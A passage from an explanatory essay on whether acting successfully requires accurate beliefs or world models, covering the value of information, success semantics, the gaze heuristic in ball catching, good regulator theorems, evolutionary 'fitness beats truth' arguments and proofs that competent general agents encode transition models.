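Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that a whole community in this situation should pay an outsider nothing to tell everybody what the future holds. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off in competitive risk-sharing markets if the economy's total demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns all its wealth.

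The result changes if people can use the information to produce more. If the forecast came early enough for both farmers to plant the right crop, each could harvest 100, which is better than any insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 working paper by Gaballo and Ordoñez, combines both effects. In the model, public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another, and whether it does more good than harm depends on which kind of protection works better.

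All of this is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent has the same options after learning as before. The farmers lose an option, because nobody will insure someone against a loss that both of them know is coming. A farmer who saw the forecast in secret would gain, since she could sign the agreement only when her own crop was going to fail. But if the other farmer suspected that she had seen it, he would refuse to sign, because her willingness would suggest that her crop was going to fail. She might then do best not to look, and to prove that she hadn't. Similarly, a shop assistant is in less danger from robbers if she doesn't know the combination of the safe, as long as the robbers know that she doesn't.

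The theorem doesn't apply to decisions about what other people should learn either, as Good pointed out in 1974. Suppose the founder has a credence of 0.6 and is about to launch, and an adviser with better information is certain that the product will succeed. To him, an 80% reliable trial can only do harm, because there is a 20% chance that it goes badly and she cancels a launch worth 100, an expected loss of 20. To her, the trial is worth 13.6. Neither is making a mistake, though they would do better if he could show her what he knows.

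### Is truth whatever makes actions succeed?

Good's theorem connects evidence with expected success. Ramsey also proposed a closer connection, between truth and success itself. In 1927 he described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some bad experiences. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and that the belief is true if the behaviour is useful.

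The philosopher J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 as "success semantics", a theory of what beliefs are about. It holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that acting on the belief satisfies the desire behind the act, whichever desire that is. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin will get his drink if it does, but not if it contains petrol. According to the theory, this is what makes his belief about gin. The condition has to cover any desire because false beliefs sometimes lead to success by luck. Somebody might take the wrong road to a restaurant and find a better one, but if he were meeting a friend, the same mistake would defeat his purpose.

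If the theory is right, beliefs are true because they are a reliable basis for action, so it is no coincidence that true beliefs are useful. The main objection is that a true belief doesn't guarantee success. A man who correctly believes that a bottle contains gin can still fail to get his gin and tonic because the tonic is flat or the glass is cracked. Requiring all his beliefs to be true doesn't solve the problem, because he may have no belief about the glass.

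A defender could say he also believes that nothing will get in his way. But then it is trivial that he succeeds when all his beliefs are true, and a chicken seems unlikely to have that thought whenever it leaves a caterpillar alone. Bence Nanay, and separately Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, have revised the theory to protect it from objections. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that these revisions don't solve the theory's problems.

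The theory also needs an account of desires, because an act succeeds only if it brings about what the agent wanted. Jake Chandler objects that Whyte doesn't explain what would satisfy any desire beyond the basic ones. Hunger may be easy to explain, since it tends to go away when we eat. It is much harder to explain, without already relying on what the desire is about, why only one state of the world would satisfy a wish for one's grandchildren to be happy after one's death.

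Even if these problems have solutions, success semantics guarantees success only to people whose relevant beliefs are all true. It doesn't follow that each extra true belief helps. Suppose a traveller's watch is ten minutes slow and she thinks the nine o'clock train leaves at ten to nine. The errors cancel out, and she reaches the platform just in time. If someone corrects only her belief about the timetable, she will arrive ten minutes after the train has left.

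## Can an agent succeed at a single task without accurate beliefs?

The traveller with the slow watch was lucky, but some systems reach a goal reliably without seeming to have any beliefs. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable by turning the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm, though nothing in the thermostat represents the weather, the walls or the people inside.

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some imaginary vehicles that are nearly as simple. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so light on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns left, towards the light. A second vehicle, whose wires don't cross, turns away from the light. The two differ only in their wiring, though someone watching might say that the first likes light and the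 second fears it.

Bacteria find food in a similar way. *E. coli* can swim in a straight line or tumble, which points it in a random new direction. Gigerenzer (2021) explains in *Embodied Heuristics* that it tumbles less when its sensors detect a rising concentration of food. It therefore tends to keep going when it is getting closer to food, and ends up nearby without working out where the food is.

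### Catching a ball

Gigerenzer, a psychologist, thinks that people often succeed like this too. His main example is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. To predict the ball's path, the player would have to estimate its starting angle and speed, its mass and the friction of the air. Gigerenzer thinks the player instead follows a rule called the gaze heuristic. He watches the ball as he runs and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze above the ground stays constant. This works once the ball is high in the air. While the ball is still rising, the player should run so that its image rises at a constant rate.

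Suppose a ball leaves the bat at 20 metres per second upwards and 10 forwards. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball is 15, 20 and 15 metres up after one, two and three seconds, and it lands after four seconds, 40 metres away. The tangent of the fielder's gaze angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

| Where the fielder stands | Tangent after 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
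|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m away, where the ball will land | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 50 m away, too far back | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 35 m away, too far forward | 0.60 | 1.33 | 3.00 |

If a fielder is in the right place to catch a ball, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rises at a steady rate. If its rise slows down, he should run forwards, and if its rise speeds up, he should run backwards. By running so that the tangent keeps rising steadily, he can meet the ball without knowing where it will land.

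In the first row the angle is about 27, 45 and 56 degrees, so it rises by less each second. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, found the same pattern in real runners, so "keep the angle constant" is a simplification. In *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, the same researchers added a second rule for balls that fly off to one side, which controls how fast the fielder has to turn to keep looking at the ball.

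According to Gigerenzer, a player who had calculated the landing point should run straight there at full speed, wait for the ball, and be able to say where it will land. In the experiments he reviews, players sometimes run in a slight arc, let the angle of gaze control their speed, and catch the ball while still running. Even experienced players are bad at judging where a ball will land.

Other researchers still think fielders predict. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes the view that skilled players look at the early part of the flight, predict where the ball will come down and run there at top speed. The two views are hard to tell apart because they usually imply similar paths. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, separated them by having twelve people chase balls in virtual reality, where gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10%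 weaker. The researchers compared a controller that follows the gaze rules with one that uses gravity and the size of the ball to keep updating a prediction of where and when the ball will land.

Only the predictive controller reproduced how gravity changed the runners' paths. The gaze rules couldn't, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive controller fitted best when it gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 0.19 and the simulated gravity a weight of 0.81, as if people mostly trusted their eyes but partly assumed that balls fall as they do on Earth. But the sample was tiny, the balls always landed three metres from where the runner started, and they vanished for the last tenth of the flight. Participants also had to press a button when they thought the ball was back at eye height, which may have encouraged them to predict.

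The gaze rules don't cover whether to run at all. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people use something other than these rules to judge whether they can catch a ball. If people have several rules, they also need a way to switch between them, a problem that *Computational elements of natural vision* raises.

So the fielder may well have a rough expectation about gravity, but he doesn't need a correct description of the ball's flight. The pilots who lost both engines over New York in 2009 didn't need to know their plane's exact path either. According to the co-pilot, they judged by eye whether they could glide to an airport. A point that the plane can't reach rises in the windshield. The airport rose, so they landed on the Hudson River. The only true belief they needed about the plane's path was that it wouldn't reach the airport.

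### Must a good regulator be a model?

A famous theorem seems to rule out such shortcuts. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that controls a system both successfully and simply must be a model of that system. They thought this applied to the brain, which regulates its owner's chances of survival. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives examples of psychologists and roboticists who have cited the theorem as proof that intelligent agents need internal models.

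In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For example, a regulator that sets a house's heating high on cold days and low on mild ones can keep the house at 20 degrees every day, so the temperature has an entropy of zero.

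The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in different ways. If those responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. So in the best regulators, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, and using only one of them would work just as well. The system's state then determines the regulator's response. Conant and Ashby call a regulator like this a model of the system.

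This is much weaker than the claim in their title, partly because the proof doesn't cover every good regulator. If the house has a gas heater and an equally good electric one, a regulator that chooses between them at random on cold days does just as well, but its response isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, and call those "unnecessarily complex".

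A bigger problem is their definition of "model". Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant angle still counts as a function of the hole's location, so the putter counts as a model of that location, although nobody could learn anything about the hole from it.

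John Wentworth adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, although we'd expect a model to be mostly for working out that state. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding in the ordinary sense. A broken heating system that leaves the house at exactly 5 degrees every day would do as well by this measure as one that keeps it at 20.

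Control theorists later proved stricter results, known as the internal model principle. In the version Thobani discusses, different states of the outside world must correspond to different states of the controller, and the controller must run on its own once regulation is perfect. This rules out the fixed putter, but Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring still qualifies, because each height of the ground under the wheel gives the spring a different length. He thinks a real model must make predictions that represent something in the world and help guide the agent's actions. Neither theorem shows that success requires such a model.

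### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what counts as having a model. In their setup, at each step an agent acts on its environment, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state.

One example is a thermostat with two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it's off. The thermostat switches off when the room reaches 24 degrees and on when the room falls to 20.

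An observer first decides what counts as success. The *good set* contains every acceptable combination of agent and environment, which here means every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A system in the good set may not stay there, since a room at 25 degrees with the heating on will soon be at 26. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of combinations within the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. One such set pairs "on" with 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, and "off" with 21, 22, 23 and 24. From any of these, the room cycles between 20 and 24 degrees forever. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

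The *belief map* then assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that go with it in the regulating set. If *R* is the regulating set, *x* a state of the agent and *y* a state of the environment, the belief in state *x* is

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

When the thermostat is on, it "believes" the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and when it is off, it "believes" the room is between 21 and 24.

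These beliefs also change as beliefs should. If the heating is on and the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, one step later it must be between 21 and 24. If the sensor shows it has reached 24, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief includes 24. If not, the room is between 21 and 23, which is within the range it already believed. The new belief may be less precise than the evidence allows, because Virgo and colleagues let agents forget, but it never excludes a temperature that is still possible. They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can assign it beliefs that update like this and always imply that its goal is being met.

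The thermostat's beliefs are even true, as long as the system starts in the regulating set. If someone opened a window in a blizzard, the room might fall to 15 degrees with the heating on. The belief would then be false, and the thermostat would fail at its task.

The thermostat's beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chooses both the good set and the regulating set. The largest regulating set for this thermostat pairs "on" with 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with 20 to 25. If the observer chooses that set, the thermostat has slightly different beliefs, and nothing in the thermostat makes one interpretation the right one.

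The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer assigns to it is, in effect, always "things are in the regulating set, and they will stay there". Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Her internal state changes with what she finds out, so the beliefs assigned to her would reflect what she knows. A thermostat is between the two, but closer to the doorstop.

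The theorem therefore covers every good regulator only because its definition of a model requires so little. Virgo and colleagues don't think it supports Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model. The theorem also applies only to systems without randomness, and they say extending it to systems with randomness isn't straightforward.

### How much does the best policy reveal?

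Another approach is to measure how much information successful behavior contains about the world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much someone would learn about an unknown environment from being told the best way to behave in it.

Their environment has *n* states, and the agent can take any of *m* actions in each. The current state and the action determine the probability of moving to each possible next state. The agent's reward depends on its current state. Its policy picks one action for each state, so there are *mⁿ* possible policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

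The calculation starts from complete ignorance, in the form of a uniform prior that treats all possible environments as equally likely. If we take an environment and swap the effects of two actions in some state, the best policy swaps those actions too. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments. Exact ties between policies have probability zero. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to one share in *mⁿ*, which provides

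log₂(*mⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *m* bits.

For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 10 × 2 = 20 bits, or two bits for each choice among four actions. The answer is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states, and whether the agent maximises its long-run average reward or a total that gives later rewards less weight.

Twenty bits is a small part of what there is to know about this environment. It has 40 pairs of a state and an action, each with nine probabilities that can vary freely, and recording these 360 numbers to the nearest percentage point would take about 1,700 bits. The best policy shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is or what the other three actions would do. An agent could follow the policy perfectly and not know what to do if its reward changed.

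The figure of 20 bits also depends on the prior. It holds for any prior that treats all the actions alike, but people often start out knowing more than that. Suppose an observer is already 97% sure, independently for each state, that the first action is best, and gives each of the others 1%. Learning the best policy would provide only about 2.4 bits on average. On Thobani's golf green, every action does equally well, so being told that a policy is optimal provides no information. Such environments have probability zero under the uniform prior, but funnels, rails and doorstops are common in real life.

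Harwood and colleagues considered only agents that see the whole state, have no memory, never randomise and behave perfectly. Within those limits, the result helps show what reliable success takes. An agent that picked one of the million policies blindly would have less than one chance in a million of picking the best. An agent that reliably picks the best policy in new environments must have received information about each environment somehow, whether through a designer, learning or natural selection.

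### Does evolution favour useful perceptions over true ones?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash think that natural selection usually doesn't give animals the accurate senses that would supply this information. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues compare two strategies. An animal using "Truth" works out the most probable state of the world behind each thing it perceives, then picks the thing whose most probable state is worth most. An animal using "Fitness-only" picks the thing with the highest expected payoff.

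Suppose an animal must choose between two bushes. The red bush has a 60% chance of holding berries worth 4 and is otherwise empty. The blue bush has a 60% chance of holding berries worth 3 and a 40% chance of holding berries worth 10. An animal using the Truth strategy compares the most likely payoffs, 4 and 3, and chooses the red bush. An animal using Fitness-only compares the average payoffs, 2.4 and 5.8, and chooses the blue one. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues proved that, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only does strictly better is at least (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. This minimum is 78% with 10 perceptions and 98% with 100.

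The name "Truth" is misleading, though, because the strategy loses by treating a 60% chance as a certainty. An animal that had accurate credences about the berries and maximised expected utility would go to the blue bush too. The theorem is a good argument against acting on your best guess alone, but it doesn't show that accurate credences are a handicap.

The simulations make a better case. In *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman had perceptual strategies compete in evolutionary games, and found that perceptions tuned to payoffs could drive accurate ones to extinction. This can happen when an animal can make only a few distinctions. Suppose it sees pools with depths from 0 to 10 in only two colours. Drinking from a pool of depth 5 is worth 5 points, and each unit deeper or shallower is worth one point less. An animal whose colours separate deep pools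 from shallow ones learns almost nothing about where to drink. It would do much better if one colour meant "between 3 and 7" and the other meant "anything else", even though the second colour groups the shallowest pools with the deepest.

Now suppose the animal also has to hide from predators, and a pool of depth *d* is worth *d* points as a hiding place.

| What the two colours separate | Average value for drinking | Average value for hiding |
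|---|---|---|
| Depths 3 to 7 from all others | 3.8 against 1.0 | 5.0 against 5.0 |
| Depths 6 to 10 from 0 to 5 | 2.0 against 2.5 | 8.0 against 2.5 |

The colours that were useful for drinking don't help with hiding. An animal that needs to do both would do best to perceive the depth itself, if it can make enough distinctions.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues reply in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that perception has to be accurate if it serves many goals without changing to suit each one. Someone may want to burn a stick one day and fight with it the next, but the stick looks the same on both days. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the distinction between useful and accurate perceptual systems disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. The argument assumes that perception stays the same when goals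 change. If an animal's eyes could retune themselves for each goal, it could use one set of colours for drinking and another for hiding, and neither would have to be accurate.

Manolo Martínez raises a different objection in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), one that applies even to an animal with one goal. He argues that Hoffman's argument works only for agents that respond to a single cue. Often an animal has to combine information from several sources to find out what is useful. For example, how useful a pool is may depend on how thirsty the animal is as well as how much water is there. The animal can't see how useful the pool is, because its eyes carry no information about thirst, but it can see how much water there is and combine that with how thirsty it is.

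Both replies seem right, but they show only that an animal benefits from accuracy about the things its various decisions depend on, not that it needs to perceive everything accurately. An animal with one simple need and one cue can do without even that limited accuracy.

### Beliefs, information or neither

An agent can succeed at a single task without accurate beliefs, if that means explicit true beliefs that it could use for other purposes or report if asked. *E. coli* finds food without any such beliefs about where the food is, and a fielder can catch a ball without being able to say where it will land.

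It could also mean that success requires information about the world, in whatever form. This is true whenever the right action depends on the circumstances and the agent succeeds by more than luck. But the information can be in the agent's construction instead of its beliefs. If Braitenberg's vehicle needs light to recharge, its wires should be crossed rather than uncrossed, and whoever wired it that way put in one bit of information about what is good for it.

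Some successes don't require accurate beliefs. The doorstop and the golfer on the sloping green succeed because their surroundings produce the result, and there is nothing they could get wrong.

Wentworth's post includes a repaired version of Conant and Ashby's theorem that shows when an agent needs something more like a real model. Suppose a visitor tours a town and learns only afterward what errand she has to run there. She wants to remember as little as she can, but the possible errands are varied enough that any difference in what she should believe about the town would matter for at least one of them. Wentworth proves that the smallest memory that always lets her choose optimally is equivalent to the full set of credences that the tour supports. If she had known all along that she would only have to post a letter, she could have forgotten everything except the way to the post office,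 which is why theorems about agents with many goals can reach stronger conclusions.

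## Does pursuing many different goals require an accurate model of the world?

Wentworth's visitor has to remember the town because she might be given any errand there. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without assuming that the agent chooses perfectly or wants to remember as little as possible. If an agent is reasonably good at a wide range of goals that take several steps, anyone who knows what it would choose can work out roughly how its environment behaves.

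The result bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Braitenberg's vehicles and the fielder's gaze rule fit this view. Richens and colleagues think the view fails for agents with many goals.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment works as in Harwood and colleagues' calculation. The transition probability is the fixed chance that an action in one state leads to a given next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Suppose the visitor's town has a station with a shuttle bus that goes to the hospital half the time and the harbour the other half. If she takes the shuttle from the station, the transition probability to the hospital is 0.5. A world model here is a set of estimates of all the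 transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the town.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Such goals can form a sequence, whose depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in it. Two sequences can also be joined by "or", so that completing either is enough. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to repair a machine through a series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

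Because the environment is random, even the best possible agent will sometimes fail, so Richens and colleagues compare an agent's success rate with that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth *n*. It also requires the agent's policy to be deterministic, meaning that the goal and the history so far determine its next action.

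Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate *p̂* of each transition probability *p*, with

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the shuttle, with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the right-hand side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
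| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |

### Finding the odds from where a choice switches

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. An observer offers the visitor a goal that she can achieve in two ways. She can wave, then take the shuttle from the station 50 times and end up at the hospital at most *k* times. Or she can clap, then take the shuttle 50 times and end up at the hospital more than *k* times. Each ride counts as two sub-goals, taking the shuttle and arriving somewhere, so 50 rides plus the gesture give the goal a depth of 101. The observer only needs to know which gesture she would make for each value of *k*.

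| *k* | Chance of at most *k* hospital trips | Chance of more than *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 90% |
| 24 | 44% | 56% |
| 25 | 56% | 44% |
| 30 | 94% | 6% |

A perfect agent claps up to *k* = 24 and waves from 25 onwards. With δ = 0.1, the visitor may choose the less likely option only if its chance is at least 90% of the other's. At 24 and 25, its chance is only about 80% of the other's, so she has to switch at the same point as the perfect agent. The observer divides 25 by 50 and gets 0.5.

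This reverses the lottery method for measuring utilities, which infers utilities from known odds. Here both options achieve the same goal, so an observer can infer the odds from where the switch occurs. If the observer knows that δ is 0.1, a switch at 25 implies a probability between about 0.485 and 0.515. The theorem's guarantee of 0.075 is much looser because it comes from a crude inequality that holds for every failure rate.

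The second row of the earlier table shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have the shuttle's odds right to within 0.022, if it does this well on every goal of depth 10,001. This is because a wrong choice on a long goal can sharply reduce the chance of success. Over 5,000 rides, the chance of more than 2,600 hospital trips is about 0.2%, so an agent that picks that option when it could have picked "at most 2,600" falls far below a tenth of the best success rate.

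If the shuttle went to the hospital only 1% of the time, however, the chance of no hospital trips in 50 rides would be 61%, so a perfect agent would wave for every value of *k*, just as it would if the shuttle never went there. An agent with goals of this depth can therefore treat a 1% chance as zero without choosing badly.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth *n*, but the proof uses only about *n* either-or goals for each transition. Someone who extracted the model could use it to plan for any goal in the town. Richens and colleagues suggest that this might help explain how AI systems acquire abilities nobody trained them for. But the agent might be unable to use the information for anything else.

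### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on computer agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent collected between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, built a model from it, and used the model to choose how to pursue its goals. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

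| Steps of experience | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the most experienced agents but made little difference for the least experienced. We should expect this if the choices of an agent with little experience reveal its own mistaken model, however closely anyone tests the agent.

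All the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well when the average failure rate was low. But the researchers had built a model into every agent, so the experiment tests whether a model can be extracted, and only the proof supports the claim that a competent agent must have one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

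A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next state. Suppose the visitor wants her next stop to be the hospital, and picks the shuttle over a taxi. An observer can infer that the shuttle is at least as likely to get her there, but the chances might be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals doesn't narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

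They conclude that world models become necessary only for goals with several steps. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a reason to qualify this. Its agents bet on whether an event will follow a series of actions. If they can bet only for or against the event, an observer can infer from their choices whether it is more likely than not, but generally not how likely it is. If they can also choose between the event and a lottery with known odds, the observer can estimate the event's probability by varying the odds and seeing where the agents switch. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4*K*²), where δ̄ is the agents' average shortfall compared with the best choices. With ten lotteries and perfect choices, this limit is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.05.

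This works even when the event is only one step away. Immediate goals are therefore uninformative because they provide nothing to measure a probability against. In the original proof, the 50 rides provide that. Nayebi's results also require only a low average shortfall, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a limit on the worst shortfall.

### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never randomises and always sees its state. Randomising makes the extraction less precise. A visitor who always tossed a coin to choose between waving and clapping would still have at least half the best possible chance of success, because the two options' chances of success add up to one. Her choices would reveal nothing, so the theorem now requires a failure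 rate below one half. For the shuttle, with δ = 0.1, the largest error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 with 50 rides, and from 0.0075 to about 0.009 with 5,000.

Cifuentes also shows that an observer can use much simpler goals. Suppose the shuttle goes to the hospital 20% of the time, and a perfect agent has to choose between one hospital trip and a run of harbour trips. It prefers seven harbour trips in a row, which have a 21% chance, but not eight, which have a 17% chance. An observer who sees these choices can infer that the true probability of a hospital trip is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

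The result for agents that can't see everything is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges. Suppose the visitor is blindfolded and never knows where she is. The either-or goals have no deadline, so she can complete the 50 rides by wandering at random for long enough, perhaps without realising she has succeeded. The only skill she needs is making the right gesture at the start, which requires knowing the shuttle's odds. She couldn't have learned them by riding blindfolded, so somebody must have told her.

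A time limit might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough. The theorem also depends on the goals being about where the visitor really is. If they concerned only what she could observe, and every place seemed the same to her, she could do perfectly without knowing anything about the shuttle. The conclusion of Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* fits this case better. If an observer can repeatedly reset the environment, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

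Agents that can't observe their whole situation also need memory. Suppose two stations look identical, but the shuttle goes to the hospital 80% of the time from one and 20% of the time from the other. A visitor who remembers which way she came can predict correctly 80% of the time whether the shuttle will go to the hospital. If she has forgotten, and is equally likely to be at either station, she will be right half the time, a shortfall of three-eighths relative to the best possible rate. Nayebi proves in general that agents with a low enough average shortfall can't confuse situations that call for opposite, confident predictions.

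### Accuracy where the goals need it

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that we shouldn't expect an agent to be equally good at every goal. They consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only their goal and current state. They prove that if such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the agent fails at a higher rate.

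The argument is that small shortfalls multiply. If an agent has 95% of the best possible chance of achieving a goal, and a longer goal requires it to succeed 45 times in a row, its relative chance falls to 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. The proof assumes that the agent does as badly at each repetition as it would at the goal alone, but an agent that planned differently for the longer goal might do better. If the proof is right, the first theorem can't be used to derive an arbitrarily accurate model from agents of this kind by keeping δ fixed while *n* grows. The theorem still applies at any particular depth, using the agent's failure rate at that depth.

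Lu and colleagues instead consider one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone, such as making exactly *r* hospital trips or exactly *r* + 1. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, its estimate is within

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 2δ)

of the truth, where *n* is now the number of tries. For the shuttle, with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.044 with 50 tries, compared with 0.075 before. With 5,000 tries it is still about 0.031, much worse than 0.0075, because the second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. The new limit is better for short goals and very competent agents.

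Lu and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding which transitions an agent understands. It calculates which probabilities would make the agent's choices reasonable, and certifies that the agent understands the transition if the true probability is among them. This requires the true probability as an input, but Lu and colleagues say that a simulator or past records can often supply it, and that the estimate itself still comes only from the agent's behaviour.

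This is a fair defence of the theorem, since someone could establish the agent's competence in another way. But it limits what we can learn from the certificates. A person who already knows the shuttle's odds can check whether the visitor's choices fit them, but can't use the procedure to discover the odds. The check also covers only the visitor's first action for each goal, so she might pass and then get lost on the way to the station. The experimental estimates were much more accurate for certified transitions than for the others, which is unsurprising because the procedure had kept only the transitions where the truth agreed with the agent's choices. With 100 tries, about 29% of sampled transitions passed at δ = 0.1, and about 7% at δ = 0.01.

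A 625-square maze gives a better idea of why local accuracy matters. When the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Errors elsewhere in its model did no harm on the first task because its route avoided them. The researchers chose the locations after learning where the model was reliable, so this is more an illustration than a test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a related theorem: an agent that does well at long tasks with a limited set of actions must encode an accurate model of those actions, but not necessarily of any others.

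### Is the extracted model a belief?

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

Suppose the visitor has an enormous book that tells her what to do next for every goal and history, and she follows it without understanding why. An observer could work out the shuttle's odds from her choices, even if no page of the book mentions them. But if asked how often the shuttle goes to the hospital, she wouldn't know, so in the ordinary sense she has no belief about it. The information came from the book's author, much as the information in Braitenberg's vehicle came from whoever wired it.

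However, Ramsey was willing to call a chicken's habit of avoiding caterpillars a belief. Someone who agrees with him could say that the visitor and her book together believe the odds are even, since they choose accordingly at every value of *k*. Calling this a belief is more plausible than saying the thermostat has one, because the answer depends less on the observer. Everyone who describes the town's states in the same way will infer roughly the same odds from the visitor's choices.

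The extracted model may be inaccurate. Suppose the visitor wrongly thinks that the shuttle goes to the hospital 60% of the time, and chooses sensibly given that belief. She will switch at 30 instead of 25, and the observer will infer a probability of 0.6. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof also works for an agent that chooses nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

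We can therefore tell whether she is right from her results, but not from her first choices. At *k* = 27 she claps, which gives her a 24% chance of success when waving would have given her 76%, so her failure rate is far above 0.1. An observer who assumed she was competent would mistake her error for a fact about the shuttle. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that any model that makes an incompetent agent's behaviour look competent must be wrong about at least one transition.

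### Does accuracy cause the success?

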